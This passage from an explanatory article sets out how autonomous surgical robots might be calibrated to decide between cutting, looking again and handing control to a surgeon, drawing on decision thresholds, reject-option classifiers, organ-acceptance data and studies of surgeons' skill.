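# Calibrating risk-taking in autonomous surgical decision systems

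## What surgical systems decide, and what makes a step risky

A surgical robot moves instruments inside a patient's body, usually through cuts about a centimetre wide. In nearly all robotic operations, a surgeon sits at a console and steers every movement. Over the past decade, research groups have built systems that carry out parts of an operation themselves, using software that reads the camera picture, computes where the instruments should go next and moves them there. Whoever builds or licenses such a system must decide how much risk it may take before it stops or calls a surgeon. Calibrating risk-taking means making the risk the system computes for a step match how often such steps fail, and setting the limit by weighing the harm a failure would do to the patient against the drawbacks of stopping.

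### Levels of autonomy

Surgical roboticists describe autonomy on a scale borrowed from the car industry. The review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Gastric Cancer Surgery* traces it to the six levels that the Society of Automotive Engineers uses for self-driving cars, from 0 (fully manual) to 5 (complete autonomy). The version for surgery that Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed in 2017 runs roughly like this:

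| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Reproduces the surgeon's hand movements | Steers everything |
| 1, assistance | Guides or limits a movement, for example by resisting motion into a forbidden zone | Keeps continuous control |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out one task, such as a row of stitches | Chooses the task, starts it and watches |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Generates plans for a task and carries one out | Selects or approves the plan |
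| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions during the operation | Supervises |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs the whole operation | Has no part in it |

The scale ranks systems by who is in control, not by how dangerous their actions are. A camera that follows the instruments by itself and scissors that cut by themselves could both count as level 2, but a camera pointing the wrong way wastes a few seconds, while a wrong cut can leave the patient needing years of treatment. For risk-taking, the level therefore matters less than which actions the machine controls and whether anyone can undo them.

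### What hospitals use and what laboratories have tried

A January 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, places most commercial systems at level 0. Nordqvist reported in September 2026 that surgeons still control the operation (*Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*). The best-known machine is the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive. Surgeons used it in about 3.15 million procedures in 2025, according to company figures cited in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026).

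There are limited exceptions. Axel Krieger, a roboticist at Johns Hopkins University, said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the US Food and Drug Administration had recently approved a camera system that follows the operation on its own. The system moves only the camera, not the surgical tools. In orthopaedics, machines that mill bone along a path approved by the surgeon date back to the 1990s. Bone keeps its shape, so a scan made before the operation remains accurate during it. Soft tissue stretches, bleeds and shifts as the patient breathes, and autonomous work on it remains largely experimental.

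Some of those experiments were done on living animals. In 2022 Krieger's Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) operated laparoscopically (through small incisions, with a camera) on a live pig, performing an anastomosis, which means stitching together two ends of a tube. According to The Robot Report, the robot needed specially marked tissue and followed a rigid, predetermined plan. A group led by Yonghao Long published a different approach in 2025. They trained control software by trial and error in a simulator, then ran it in a live animal on three assisting tasks: holding tissue back, picking up gauze and placing clips. In September 2026 Yee and colleagues went further and let a learned system cut through tissue with electric current in live rabbits.

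The humanoid robots that made news in July 2026 do not belong on this list because a surgeon steered them from a console. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) reports two gallbladder removals in live pigs, both done this way. Outlook Business' *Who Is 'Surgie'?* disputes accounts of an AI-powered surgeon on the same grounds. The study tested whether a general-purpose robot can hold ordinary surgical tools steadily enough, and the results were mixed. On the bench, the instrument tip kept to a straight line within about 1.3 mm but strayed by about 10 mm when tracing a circle 80 mm across. According to the American College of Surgeons, the investigators think clinical use is years away.

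### Three decisions

"How much risk may the system take?" has no single answer, because an operation contains several decisions with different alternatives.

The surgeon and patient decide days or weeks ahead whether to operate, weighing the disease against the operation. The natural tool for this decision is the treatment threshold, the probability at which operating and not operating have equal expected value. The experimental systems described here start work after the decision has been made.

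During an operation, a surgeon has to decide, often several times, whether to take an irreversible step now, such as cutting a duct. The surgeon has exposed a structure, believes it is the right one, and can cut it or wait. Waiting allows the surgeon to clear away more tissue, look from another angle, X-ray the ducts, or change the plan to a safer operation, but each of these takes time and carries some risk of its own. Most movements in surgery don't require this decision, because an instrument that misses its target can be repositioned.

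In a handover, the system stops acting and gives control to a surgeon, either at its own request or the surgeon's. If a robot arm reaches the end of its range while the anatomy is clear, a surgeon can solve the problem at once. If the anatomy is inflamed and scarred, the surgeon may be no better able than the system to tell which tube is which, and the handover helps only if the surgeon does something different, such as choosing a safer operation. A low threshold for handing over is therefore of little use without a good fallback, meaning whatever happens when the system does not act.

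### Clipping and cutting the duct

Gallbladder removal, or cholecystectomy, shows the three decisions clearly. Surgeons in the United States perform over 750,000 of these operations a year, according to *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), and autonomous systems have already practised the most delicate part.

The gallbladder is a small sac under the liver that stores bile. A short tube, the cystic duct, connects it to the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. The cystic artery supplies the gallbladder with blood. To remove the gallbladder, the surgeon closes the cystic duct and artery with clips, then cuts them. The main bile duct lies close by, and inflammation can pull it out of place so that it looks like the cystic duct. A surgeon who clips and cuts the main duct by mistake blocks the only route for bile to leave the liver, or leaves it open. The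 patient may face leaking bile, infection, jaundice and a major operation to rebuild the connection, and some patients die.

Surgeons guard against this with the critical view of safety, a condition that the dissection must meet before anyone places a clip. It requires that the surgeon has cleared fat and fibrous tissue from the triangle between the cystic duct, the liver and the main duct, has freed the lower part of the gallbladder from the liver behind it, and can see exactly two structures running into the gallbladder. If the surgeon cannot get this view, the rule is to turn to one of the alternatives above rather than cut on a guess. The critical view is thus a test for whether to take the irreversible step, and it does not require anyone to state a probability.

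Large series tend to find injury to the main bile duct in a few per thousand operations, though the rate varies with the country, the period and the definition of injury. At an assumed three per thousand, 750,000 operations a year would result in about 2,250 injuries. A machine would need to know the risk of cutting a particular tube in a particular patient. The overall rate is a poor guide to that risk because it averages over easy and hard gallbladders and includes operations in which surgeons stopped in time.

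### SRT-H

The Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT-H) has come closest to this step. Kim, Chen and colleagues from Johns Hopkins, Stanford and the company Optosurgical reported in *Science Robotics* in July 2025 that it completed the clipping and cutting phase without human intervention on eight out of eight pig gallbladders that were not in its training data. The experiments were ex vivo, on tissue removed from the body, so there was no bleeding or breathing.

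SRT-H learned by imitation. People operated a research version of the da Vinci by remote control, and the software learned to reproduce their movements from the camera images. Hansen and colleagues report over 18,000 demonstrations from 34 pig gallbladders, totaling about 20 hours, and divide the phase into 17 tasks. The robot grasps the neck of the gallbladder, places three clips on the left tube, cuts it, and then does the same on the right tube, returning to a resting position between one clip or cut and the next. To get many repetitions from one organ, the team used clips that did not latch and scissors that did not fully close, and made the real clip and cut only at the end.

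Two networks share the work. The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) calls them a high-level and a low-level policy, a policy being a rule that turns what the sensors register into an action. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary by DeepLearning.AI, gives the sequence:

1. Every three seconds the high-level policy takes in the five most recent frames from the endoscope, the camera inside the body.
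2. It puts out a task instruction in words (place the second clip on the left tube), a corrective instruction (move the right arm to the right) and a correction flag, which is either true or false.
3. If the flag is false, the low-level policy receives the task instruction. If it is true, it receives the corrective one.
4. The low-level policy combines that instruction with pictures from the endoscope and from cameras on the instruments, and generates about two seconds of movement.

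The flag works because the team recorded recoveries as well as ordinary demonstrations. In a recovery, the operator deliberately put an instrument in the wrong place and then showed how to correct it. In the tests, the system corrected itself about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science. Videos on the *SRT-H* page show a grasper that misses the gallbladder and a clip applier that overshoots. In a third video, the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once, and the high-level policy redirects it to one. This last mistake is the serious one because it concerns which structure the clip will close on.

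According to the summary, the high-level policy gave the right next step 97% of the time, the right flag 95% of the time and the right corrective instruction 70% of the time. It makes twenty decisions a minute, so at 95% accuracy about one flag a minute would be wrong if errors were spread evenly. Most of those errors do no harm, because the instrument has barely moved by the time the next decision comes three seconds later. But a correction three seconds after the scissors cut is too late, and the 95% average doesn't show how reliable the flag is at the moment they close.

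People also did much of the deciding before the robot moved. Hansen and colleagues explain that the tissues for the dataset first had to be dissected to the critical view, and that the team left out about 10% of them for abnormal anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct. The task names refer to a left tube and a right tube, which are "typically" the duct and the artery. So in training, people had already identified the cystic duct, the step where mistakes injure patients, and the system could tell the duct from the artery by position. Krieger told Science Friday that a surgeon could stop the robot and take over at any time, though none had to. People also loaded the clips and changed the tools. SRT-H is therefore strong evidence that a machine can carry out a long chain of delicate movements and correct its own slips, but much weaker evidence on whether a machine can judge when to cut.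 Eight successes are also too few to show much about rare failures.

Neither the project page nor the abstract of Kim and colleagues mentions an explicit uncertainty estimate, a computed measure of how far to trust the system's output. The design they describe does have the flag, but it is a yes or a no, so nobody can set a stricter threshold for cutting than for grasping. A "yes" also leads to another attempt by the robot, never to a request for a surgeon. Tying control to certainty predates SRT-H. The review *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes STAR as blending the surgeon's control with the robot's according to how certain the system was.

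### What the systems of 2026 add

Yee and colleagues tested robotic appendix removal on live rabbits, where a mistake could cause real harm. Surgeons first recorded 849 demonstrations on four rabbits, using ordinary hand-held instruments with sensors clipped to them. The policy trained on these demonstrations then operated on four other rabbits with two robot arms. It finished in three of them, with 15 to 34 seconds of robot control in each. In the fourth, a joint safety limit halted the robot as the surgeon was handing control to it, and the surgeon completed the operation by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation.

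Current could flow only if five conditions held at once. The policy's output for "fire" had to exceed a set value, it had to do so twice in a row, the jaws of the cutting instrument had to be closed, the system had to be armed, and a human operator had to release an interlock. Unlike SRT-H's flag, these conditions specifically guard the irreversible step. They check that the command is steady and the instrument is ready, but not that the jaws hold the right tissue, and the decision uses no estimate of the probability that they do.

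The surgeon still made much of that judgement. The team had planned for software to recognise the phase of the operation from the video, but with the camera used in the live animals, the software agreed with the surgeon on only 24.6% of control steps. The surgeon therefore announced each phase, including the cut, by pressing a key. Before handing over control, the surgeon also compared the starting position with the range in the demonstrations. This was a crude check for distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was trained on and those it is used on. In two of the three completed operations, only four of the six measurements were inside the range, and the team went ahead. Both outcomes were good, but two animals are too few to tell whether the check was too strict or the team was lucky.

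Other work from 2026 covers a wider range of cases. In *SurgVIL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a cutting policy partly on surgical videos and find that adding the videos substantially improves performance on unfamiliar tissue. Their tests include gallbladders in which the duct and artery are swapped or the dissection is incomplete, much the kind of anatomy that the SRT-H dataset left out. However, the tube to be cut already has three clips on it when the robot starts, so people again have to identify it. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* pairs an autonomous assistant with a human surgeon in a simulated gallbladder removal that includes isolating the cystic duct, which brings the machine a little closer to the dissection needed for the critical view.

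Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical WAM*, tested their model's control of a robot only in simulation, where average success on four tasks rose from 63.5% to 77.8% when the model was first trained on surgical video. They report the same trend on recorded video from a real surgical robot. Their model predicts the coming camera frames together with the robot's movements. They use this prediction to help the model learn from fewer demonstrations, but it could also make a system more cautious. The system could compare the predicted frames with what the camera then shows, and treat a large gap as a reason to stop before the scissors close.

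## When a risky step is worth taking

A warning sign, such as a gap between the predicted camera frames and the real ones, can guide a robot only once someone has decided how large a chance of failure justifies stopping. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced a method for this kind of decision, the treatment threshold, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975. They meant it for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient when the diagnosis is uncertain. With one addition, the same calculation gives a threshold for handing control to a surgeon.

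### The treatment threshold

Suppose a patient has gallstones and pain in the upper abdomen. Many people have gallstones without symptoms, so the pain may have another cause, and removing the gallbladder would then be an unnecessary operation. The decision depends on the probability p that the gallbladder is causing the pain and on two other quantities, which *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) defines. The benefit B is how much better off a patient with the disease is with treatment than without it. The harm H is how much worse off a patient without the disease is with treatment than without it.

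An operation brings B with probability p and costs H with probability 1 − p. On average it beats doing nothing when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which rearranges to:

p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. If B is 9 and H is 1, the threshold is 10%. It is this low because missing the disease is assumed to be nine times as bad as operating needlessly.

Suppose one surgeon has more complications than most, so the true H is 3. The threshold rises to 3/12, or 25%. If this surgeon keeps using 10%, operating on patients whose probability is between 10% and 25% does harm on average. Among 100 patients with a probability of 15%, 15 gain 9 points each and 85 lose 3 points each, a net loss of 120 points. For a surgeon whose H is 1, the same 100 operations would produce a net gain of 50. Whether a patient should have the operation therefore depends partly on who performs it,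 and surgeons differ both in their results and in the thresholds they apply.

The 25% threshold is probably too low, because patients who need the operation can also have complications. Djulbegovic and colleagues give a version of the formula that allows for this. If the extra risk of complications applies to everyone, B drops from 9 to 7 while H rises to 3, and the threshold becomes 30%. Their version also includes a weight for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. A patient who minds them twice as much has a threshold twice as high.

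Few doctors calculate any of this at the bedside. Djulbegovic and colleagues observe that the calculated thresholds often look implausible compared with what doctors do. In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the need to put a number on every harm in advance. In their method, the doctor instead starts from the probability and calculates (1 − p)/p, the ratio of harms at which acting and not acting are equally good. At a probability of 20% the ratio is 4, so the surgeon only has to ask whether leaving a diseased gallbladder in place is at least four times as bad as taking out a healthy one. This question is easier to answer than "what is H?", and a patient can help to answer it.

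### The handover threshold

The method also applies to decisions other than treatment. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* proposes the broader term "decision threshold" to include choices such as referring a patient to a higher level of care. A robot that hands over to a surgeon is making this kind of referral, but the formula needs an extra term because the surgeon may also fail.

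Let f be the system's chance of failing at the step, h the surgeon's chance of failing at the same step, E the cost of an error and D the cost of the handover itself, which includes the delay, the longer anaesthetic and the surgeon's time. If the system acts, the expected cost is fE. If it hands over, the expected cost is D + hE. Acting is better when fE is less than D + hE, or, dividing by E:

f < h + D/E

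For example, suppose cutting the main bile duct carries a penalty of 100 points and a handover carries a penalty of 1 point. If the surgeon cuts the main bile duct by mistake in 0.3% of such cases, the system should act whenever its chance of making the same mistake is below 0.3% + 1%, or 1.3%. If the surgeon makes the mistake in 1% of cases, the threshold is 2%.

If the surgeon never failed, the threshold would be D/E, or a 1% chance of error, and the treatment formula gives the same answer. Cutting the right tube avoids the 1-point penalty for a handover, so B is 1. Cutting the wrong tube loses 100 points but avoids the same penalty, so H is 99. The system then needs to be 99% sure of the tube, which leaves a 1% chance of error. The handover threshold is the treatment threshold with a fallible surgeon in place of "no treatment".

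D depends heavily on how the hospital organises the work. If a surgeon is already at the console, D for a handover might be 0.1 points instead of 1, and the threshold would fall from 1.3% to 0.4%. If one surgeon supervises three operating rooms, D is higher and the machine should persist for longer. A threshold worked out in one hospital may therefore be wrong for another that uses the same robot.

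The losses must also match the event whose probability the system estimates. Suppose that the system puts a clip on the wrong tube in 1% of cases, that somebody notices half of these errors before they do any harm, and that the rest cause an injury, which counts as a loss of 100 points. The average loss from a wrong clip is then 50 points, and the expected loss is 1% of 50, or 0.5. A designer can get the same result by multiplying the 0.5% chance of an injury by 100. But multiplying 0.5% by 50 accounts twice for the errors that are caught in time, and makes the step look half as dangerous as it is. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of a related mistake in medicine, where doctors define a disease by the outcome that the treatment is meant to prevent and then count this outcome in both the probability and the loss.

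### Overrating the surgeon

Overrating the surgeon makes the system hand over too often, so assuming that the surgeon is very good is less prudent than it seems. Suppose a designer believes that h is 0.3% when it is really 1%. The system will hand over whenever its own risk is above 1.3%, although it should keep acting up to 2%. In a case where the system's risk is 1.6%, the designer expects handing over to lower the risk to 1.3%. Handing over actually raises it to 2%, which leaves the patient worse off by 0.4 percentage points. If the designer underrates the surgeon instead, the system will keep acting in cases it should hand over.

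Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove the rule in general form for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. They study a small classifier that can pass an input to a larger one that needs more computation. It should do so only when the larger classifier's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than the penalty for using the larger one, which in the notation above means that f − h is greater than D/E. They also show that the loss from a wrong choice is proportional to how far the case lies from the threshold, so only large errors in estimating f or h can do much damage.

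Most practical systems use a simpler policy and defer whenever their own confidence is low, regardless of who will decide instead. Jitkrittum and colleagues find that this works well when the second decision maker is about equally reliable on every input. It can fail badly when the second is a specialist who does well on only some inputs, because the first then hands over cases that the second handles even worse.

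Gallbladder surgery looks more like the specialist case, because the operations that a robot would hand over are also harder than average for the surgeon. Suppose the robot's risk with a badly scarred gallbladder is 5.5% and the surgeon's is 5%. With a threshold fixed at 1.3%, the robot hands over the case, and the expected harm is 6 points (1 for the handover plus 5 for the surgeon's risk), compared with 5.5 if the robot carries on. Both figures are unacceptably high, so it would be better to do something other than cut.

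The surgeon's risk also changes over the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared about 83% of healthy cases early in the morning but 72% late in the morning. Their system tracks how often an expert has recently been right and defers less when that record worsens. It made better decisions than a standard system on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, though the experts were simulated. This approach would be hard to apply to duct injuries because they are rare. A surgeon with a true rate of 0.3% injures about one duct in 333 operations, so even a doubling of the risk in the afternoon would take years to show in the record.

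### Chow's reject option

Computer scientists reached a similar rule before Pauker and Kassirer did. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for when a pattern recognition system should refuse to classify an input. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state this rule as refusing when the expected loss from classifying the input exceeds a fixed penalty for refusing.

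The fixed rejection cost in Chow's rule has to cover everything that happens after the refusal. Chow's rule and the handover rule give the same decision if the surgeon's risk is the same for every patient, because D + hE is then a constant (1.3 points in the example). If the surgeon's risk varies, a single rejection cost will be too low for some patients and too high for others.

This cost is hard to set in surgery. Franc and colleagues point out that errors and rejections may be measured in different physical units, such as bile duct injuries and minutes of operating time. They describe two ways to avoid setting a cost. A hospital can fix the highest acceptable selective risk (the failure rate among cases in which the system acts) and maximize coverage (the share of cases in which it acts). Or it can fix the coverage and minimize selective risk. They prove that both approaches lead to the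 same kind of policy as Chow's, a cut-off on the risk of the individual case.

A target such as "no more than 1% of the machine's cuts may fail" is easier to discuss in a hospital committee than a rule such as "a handover loses 1 point", but it limits only the average risk. If half of the cases carry a risk of 0.5% and half a risk of 1.5%, a system that takes them all meets the target exactly, and half of its patients face a risk above 1%. The target also implies a penalty for handovers, which nobody has to state or defend.

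Chow's rule has a more serious weakness for a learned system, which is that it assumes the probabilities are true. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, conclude from the literature that the rule is not appropriate when a system has estimated its probabilities from data, as every surgical robot would. They recommend choosing the cut-off from the system's record, by comparing how many errors and false alarms each possible cut-off would have produced. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate cut-off for each class of input.

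Separate thresholds make sense for a robot because E, the penalty for an error, varies so much between movements. The penalty might be 0.5 points for a missed grasp and 100 for a wrong cut. If handing over to a surgeon carries a penalty of 1 point, the robot should never call one over a single grasp that it can repeat, since even a certain miss would lose only 0.5 points. It should call one over a cut with a 1.3% risk of error, because the expected penalty is 1.3 points.

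### When there are more than two options

The formula compares acting now with handing over now. Before an irreversible step there is usually another possibility, which is to look again.

Suppose the robot estimates a 1% chance that it is about to cut the wrong tube. This is below 1.3%, so the formula recommends cutting, with an expected loss of 1 point. Suppose the robot can also take a second look from another angle, at a loss of 0.1 points, which catches 80% of wrong tubes and raises a false alarm on 5% of right ones. After an alarm, the system hands over to the surgeon, at a loss of 1.3 points. The expected loss is then about 0.37 points: 0.1 for the look, 0.2 for the wrong tubes it misses and about 0.07 for the handovers. Looking again is far better than either cutting or handing over immediately, and it remains better even if the surgeon's risk after an alarm is 5% instead of 0.3%.

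Pauker and Kassirer dealt with this kind of choice in their second paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). When a doctor can order a test, there are two thresholds for the probability of disease instead of one. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability is below the lower threshold, and treat without testing if it is above the higher one. The test is worth doing only between the two, where its result can change the decision. With the numbers above, the robot should cut without another look if the risk is below about 0.2%, look again if it is between 0.2% and 5.4%, and hand over at once if it is higher.

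The calculation depends on the second look bringing new information. If it uses the same camera and software, it may repeat the first mistake. With a catch rate of 20% instead of 80%, the expected loss is 0.97 points, hardly better than cutting straight away. An X-ray of the ducts is more burdensome than a change of angle, but it shows the anatomy differently and can reveal errors that the camera cannot. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds the choice of extra information to the deferral rule. The system chooses an expert and a source of advice together, and obtains the advice only if it reduces the expected loss by more than the penalty for obtaining it. A surgeon with an X-ray and a surgeon without one then count as separate options with separate risks.

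Waiting can be harmful. If the cystic artery tears, the patient loses blood until someone closes it, and a surgeon may need half a minute to take control. If this delay raises D from 1 point to 10, the handover threshold rises from 1.3% to 10.3%. Doctors reason in the same way about treating diseases. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria treatment, which doctors may give even when malaria is not very probable because it can kill quickly, with chemotherapy, before which they want to be almost certain of the diagnosis.

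Bleeding raises f as well as the threshold, so it doesn't always justify placing a clip. Blood hides the ducts, and a clip placed blindly can close the main one. If the robot's risk has risen to 15%, it should still hand over. The best immediate action may be to press on the vessel, which slows the bleeding, does nothing irreversible and gives the surgeon time to take control. The robot must not hold still, although that is a good fallback during an uneventful dissection.

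When a gallbladder is scarred, the surgeon can do a partial removal, which takes out most of the gallbladder but leaves the part nearest the ducts to avoid cutting in the dangerous area. This makes a bile leak more likely, and the part left behind sometimes causes trouble later. The surgeon can also convert to open surgery, which means making a large cut and operating by direct sight and touch, but recovery is slower and the scarring is still there. The comparison should include both options, each with its own drawbacks and risks. The table uses illustrative figures, with 3 points deducted for a partial removal in itself and a 0.2% risk that it injures the main duct.

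| Option | Clear anatomy (robot's risk 1%, surgeon's 0.3%) | Scarred anatomy (robot's risk 5.5%, surgeon's 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot cuts | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| Surgeon takes over and cuts | 1.3 | 6.0 |
| Surgeon takes over and removes part of the gallbladder | 4.2 | 4.2 |

When the anatomy is scarred, partial removal is the best of the three options, and it lowers the handover threshold from 6% to 4.2%. It is a poor choice when the anatomy is clear, and there it doesn't affect the threshold. The robot should therefore hand over sooner when the surgeon has a safer alternative and will use it.

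### Risk, uncertainty about the risk, and risk attitude

Making the system "more cautious" can mean several things, which call for different changes to the software. Sevim and Felder (2022), in *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion*, separate risk, where the probabilities are known, from ambiguity, where the decision maker doesn't know which of several probabilities is right. Attitudes to risk and ambiguity are a separate factor, because two people can agree on all the probabilities and still choose differently.

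Suppose the robot's risk averages 1%, but is 0.2% in half of the cases and 1.8% in the other half, and the system cannot tell them apart. Someone who is neutral about ambiguity uses the average and lets the robot cut every time, for an expected loss of 1 point per case. If the system could identify which half a case belonged to, it would cut in the safer half and hand over in the other, reducing the average loss to 0.75 points. Even someone who is neutral about ambiguity therefore has a reason to find out more about the risk.

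A more risk-averse hospital might count a duct injury as 200 points instead of 100, which would lower the handover threshold from 1.3% to 0.8%. At 1,000 points, the threshold would be 0.4%. It can never fall below 0.3%, the surgeon's own failure rate, because a higher E also applies to injuries the surgeon causes. To justify a lower threshold, someone has to hold that an injury by a machine is worse than the same injury by a surgeon. That is a moral position rather than a matter of caution, and it raises the question of who may set the point values.

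Risk aversion can favour either acting or holding back, depending on where the uncertainty lies. The economist Louis Eeckhoudt found that when the diagnosis is uncertain and the treatment reliable, risk-averse people treat more readily, because treatment protects them against the worst outcome. When the diagnosis is certain but the treatment may fail, they treat less readily. Sevim and Felder build on his work and show that ambiguity aversion shifts the treatment thresholds in the same directions. Cutting a duct in a stable patient resembles the treatment that may fail, so a risk-averse designer would have the robot hold back. When an artery is bleeding, the worst outcomes may come from doing nothing, in which case risk aversion would favour acting.

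### Declined organs

Transplant surgery shows on a large scale how refusing risks can harm patients. When a donor dies, a doctor must decide, often at night and with little information, whether to accept an imperfect organ for a patient on the waiting list. Declining protects the patient from receiving a bad organ, but they must keep waiting while their own organ fails.

*Risk Aversion, Organ Utilization and Changing Behavior* (Sharif, 2022) reviews what happens to patients after a transplant centre refuses an organ. In a study of 9,628 Americans waiting for a heart, centres accepted between 12% and 62% of the offers made for their highest-priority patients, after adjustment for donor and patient differences. Each 10% increase in a centre's acceptance rate was associated with a 27% lower death rate on its waiting list, and five-year results after transplantation were no worse. For livers,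 each 5-percentage-point drop in acceptance was associated with 27% higher odds of dying while waiting. American centres discarded about 18% of donated kidneys, compared with 9% in France. One group of researchers estimated that if the United States had followed French practice, 17,435 of the discarded kidneys could have given patients about 132,000 years of working transplants.

These findings are associations, and centres that accept more organs may be better in other ways that the adjustments do not account for. The kidney figure comes from a model. Still, the heart study is hard to reconcile with the view that declining an organ is the safe choice, because the centres that took more risks lost fewer patients on the waiting list and did not have more failures after transplant.

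Sharif attributes part of the problem to people's tendency to blame the surgeon for a death after a transplant but the disease for a death on the waiting list. The official statistics reinforced this tendency. Until the end of 2021, American regulators judged transplant programmes on how patients and organs fared after the operation, so declining an organ could never count against a centre. They then approved new measures that include deaths before transplantation and the share of offers that a centre accepts.

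A developer who reports only injuries that happen while the robot is in control creates the same incentive. Every difficult case handed to a surgeon improves the robot's record, even if the surgeon then cuts the wrong duct. To detect this, a hospital would also have to follow patients after a handover and count their injuries, delays and changes of operation alongside those of patients whose operations the robot completed.

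## How surgeons differ in skill and in their decisions

Transplant centres differ widely in the donor hearts they accept, and surgeons disagree about whether to operate on gallbladders, shoulders and knees. Two surgeons who see the same patient may decide differently because one has better technical skill, diagnoses more accurately or minds a bad outcome more, or because they hold different beliefs about how much the operation helps or harms. Each cause calls for a different remedy, and nobody can tell from an operating rate alone which cause is responsible.

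### Four surgeons with the same operating rate

Suppose 200 patients with gallstones and pain come to a surgeon. For 100 of them the chance that the gallbladder is causing the pain is 15%, and for the other 100 it is 60%. As in the earlier example, a patient who needs the operation gains 9 points from it. A patient who doesn't need it loses 1 point if the surgeon is skilled, or 3 points if the surgeon has more complications. The treatment threshold is therefore 10% for the skilled surgeon and 25% for the other.

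Dr Adams is skilled and knows it, so she uses a threshold of 10% and operates on all 200 patients. Dr Brown has more complications but believes he is as good as Adams, so he does the same. The hospital counts 200 operations for each, but Adams's patients gain 550 points in total and Brown's gain 300. If both surgeons turned away the 100 patients with a 15% chance, Brown's total would rise to 420 and Adams's would fall to 500, so a hospital that told both to operate less would help his patients and harm hers.

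Two other surgeons could perform the same 200 operations. Dr Clark gets the same results as Brown and knows it, but she thinks a complication is only a third as bad as her colleagues do, so her threshold is only 10%. Dr Davis also gets the same results as Brown and correctly uses a threshold of 25%, but he can't tell the two groups of patients apart. Of the 200 patients, 37.5% need the operation, so he gives every patient a 37.5% chance of needing it and operates on them all.

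| Surgeon | Points lost by a patient who didn't need surgery | Threshold used | Reason for operating on the 15% group | What could change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 1 | 10% | Skill makes it worthwhile | No change needed |
| Brown | 3 | 10% | Wrong belief about his own results | Seeing his complication rate |
| Clark | 3 | 10% | Risk attitude | A discussion of values, including the patient's |
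| Davis | 3 | 25% | Inaccurate diagnosis | A better test |

In real surgeons, these causes occur together. A surgeon can also be wrong about the operation rather than about himself. For example, he may know his complication rate exactly but overestimate how often the operation relieves pain.

### Skill and complications

Surgeons had long assumed that better technique means fewer complications, but there was little data to show it. Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues (2013), in *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery*, asked 20 weight-loss surgeons in Michigan to each submit one video of a gastric bypass, which makes a small pouch from the upper stomach and connects it to the gut further down. At least ten other surgeons, who didn't know whose work they were watching, rated each video from 1 to 5. The researchers compared the ratings with complication rates among 10,343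 patients in a registry, adjusting for the patients' own risks.

The surgeons' average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. In the lowest-rated quarter, 14.5% of patients had complications and 0.26% died, compared with 5.2% and 0.05% in the highest-rated quarter. The lowest-rated surgeons also took longer, averaging 137 minutes per operation compared with 98 for the highest-rated. The complication rates differ by a factor of 2.8, which is close to the difference between Adams and Brown. But each quarter included only five of the 20 surgeons, and each surgeon was rated on only one video, which they chose themselves.

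A letter to the journal, *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), warned that the finding might not hold for other types of surgery, because the technique for a bypass is fairly standard. Later results were mixed. In *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy*, Varban, Thumma and colleagues (2019) collected videos of 25 surgeons performing a simpler operation, which removes most of the stomach and leaves a narrow tube. Skill ratings ranged from 2.73 to 4.60, almost as widely as in the bypass study, but did not correlate with overall complication rates. Patients of the top-rated quarter of surgeons did have lower rates of bleeding (0.85% against 1.27%) and repeat operations (0.24% against 0.92%).

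Even those differences may not come from technical skill, since practice and choice of technique could explain part of the gap. The top-rated surgeons performed about 224 of these operations a year, compared with 73 for the bottom quarter. Most of the top-rated surgeons also reinforced the line of staples and inspected the stomach with an endoscope during the operation, while none of the bottom quarter did either.

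Skill in one operation may also be a poor predictor of results in another. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* (Varban, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) compared 20 surgeons' skill ratings for the gastric bypass with their results for the sleeve operation. Complication rates for the sleeve were 5.7% for surgeons rated in the top quarter, 6.4% for the middle half and 5.5% for the bottom quarter. If ratings for one operation don't predict results in another on the same organ, a hospital cannot use one general skill score as the surgeon's chance of failure at a particular step.

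Skill seems to affect the harms of the bypass more than its benefits. In *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery*, patients of the best-rated surgeons had lost 67.2% of their excess weight after a year, compared with 68.5% for patients of the worst-rated. Diabetes also went away slightly more often among patients of the worst-rated surgeons. In the threshold formula, greater skill would then mean a lower H and much the same B, which is how Adams differs from Brown.

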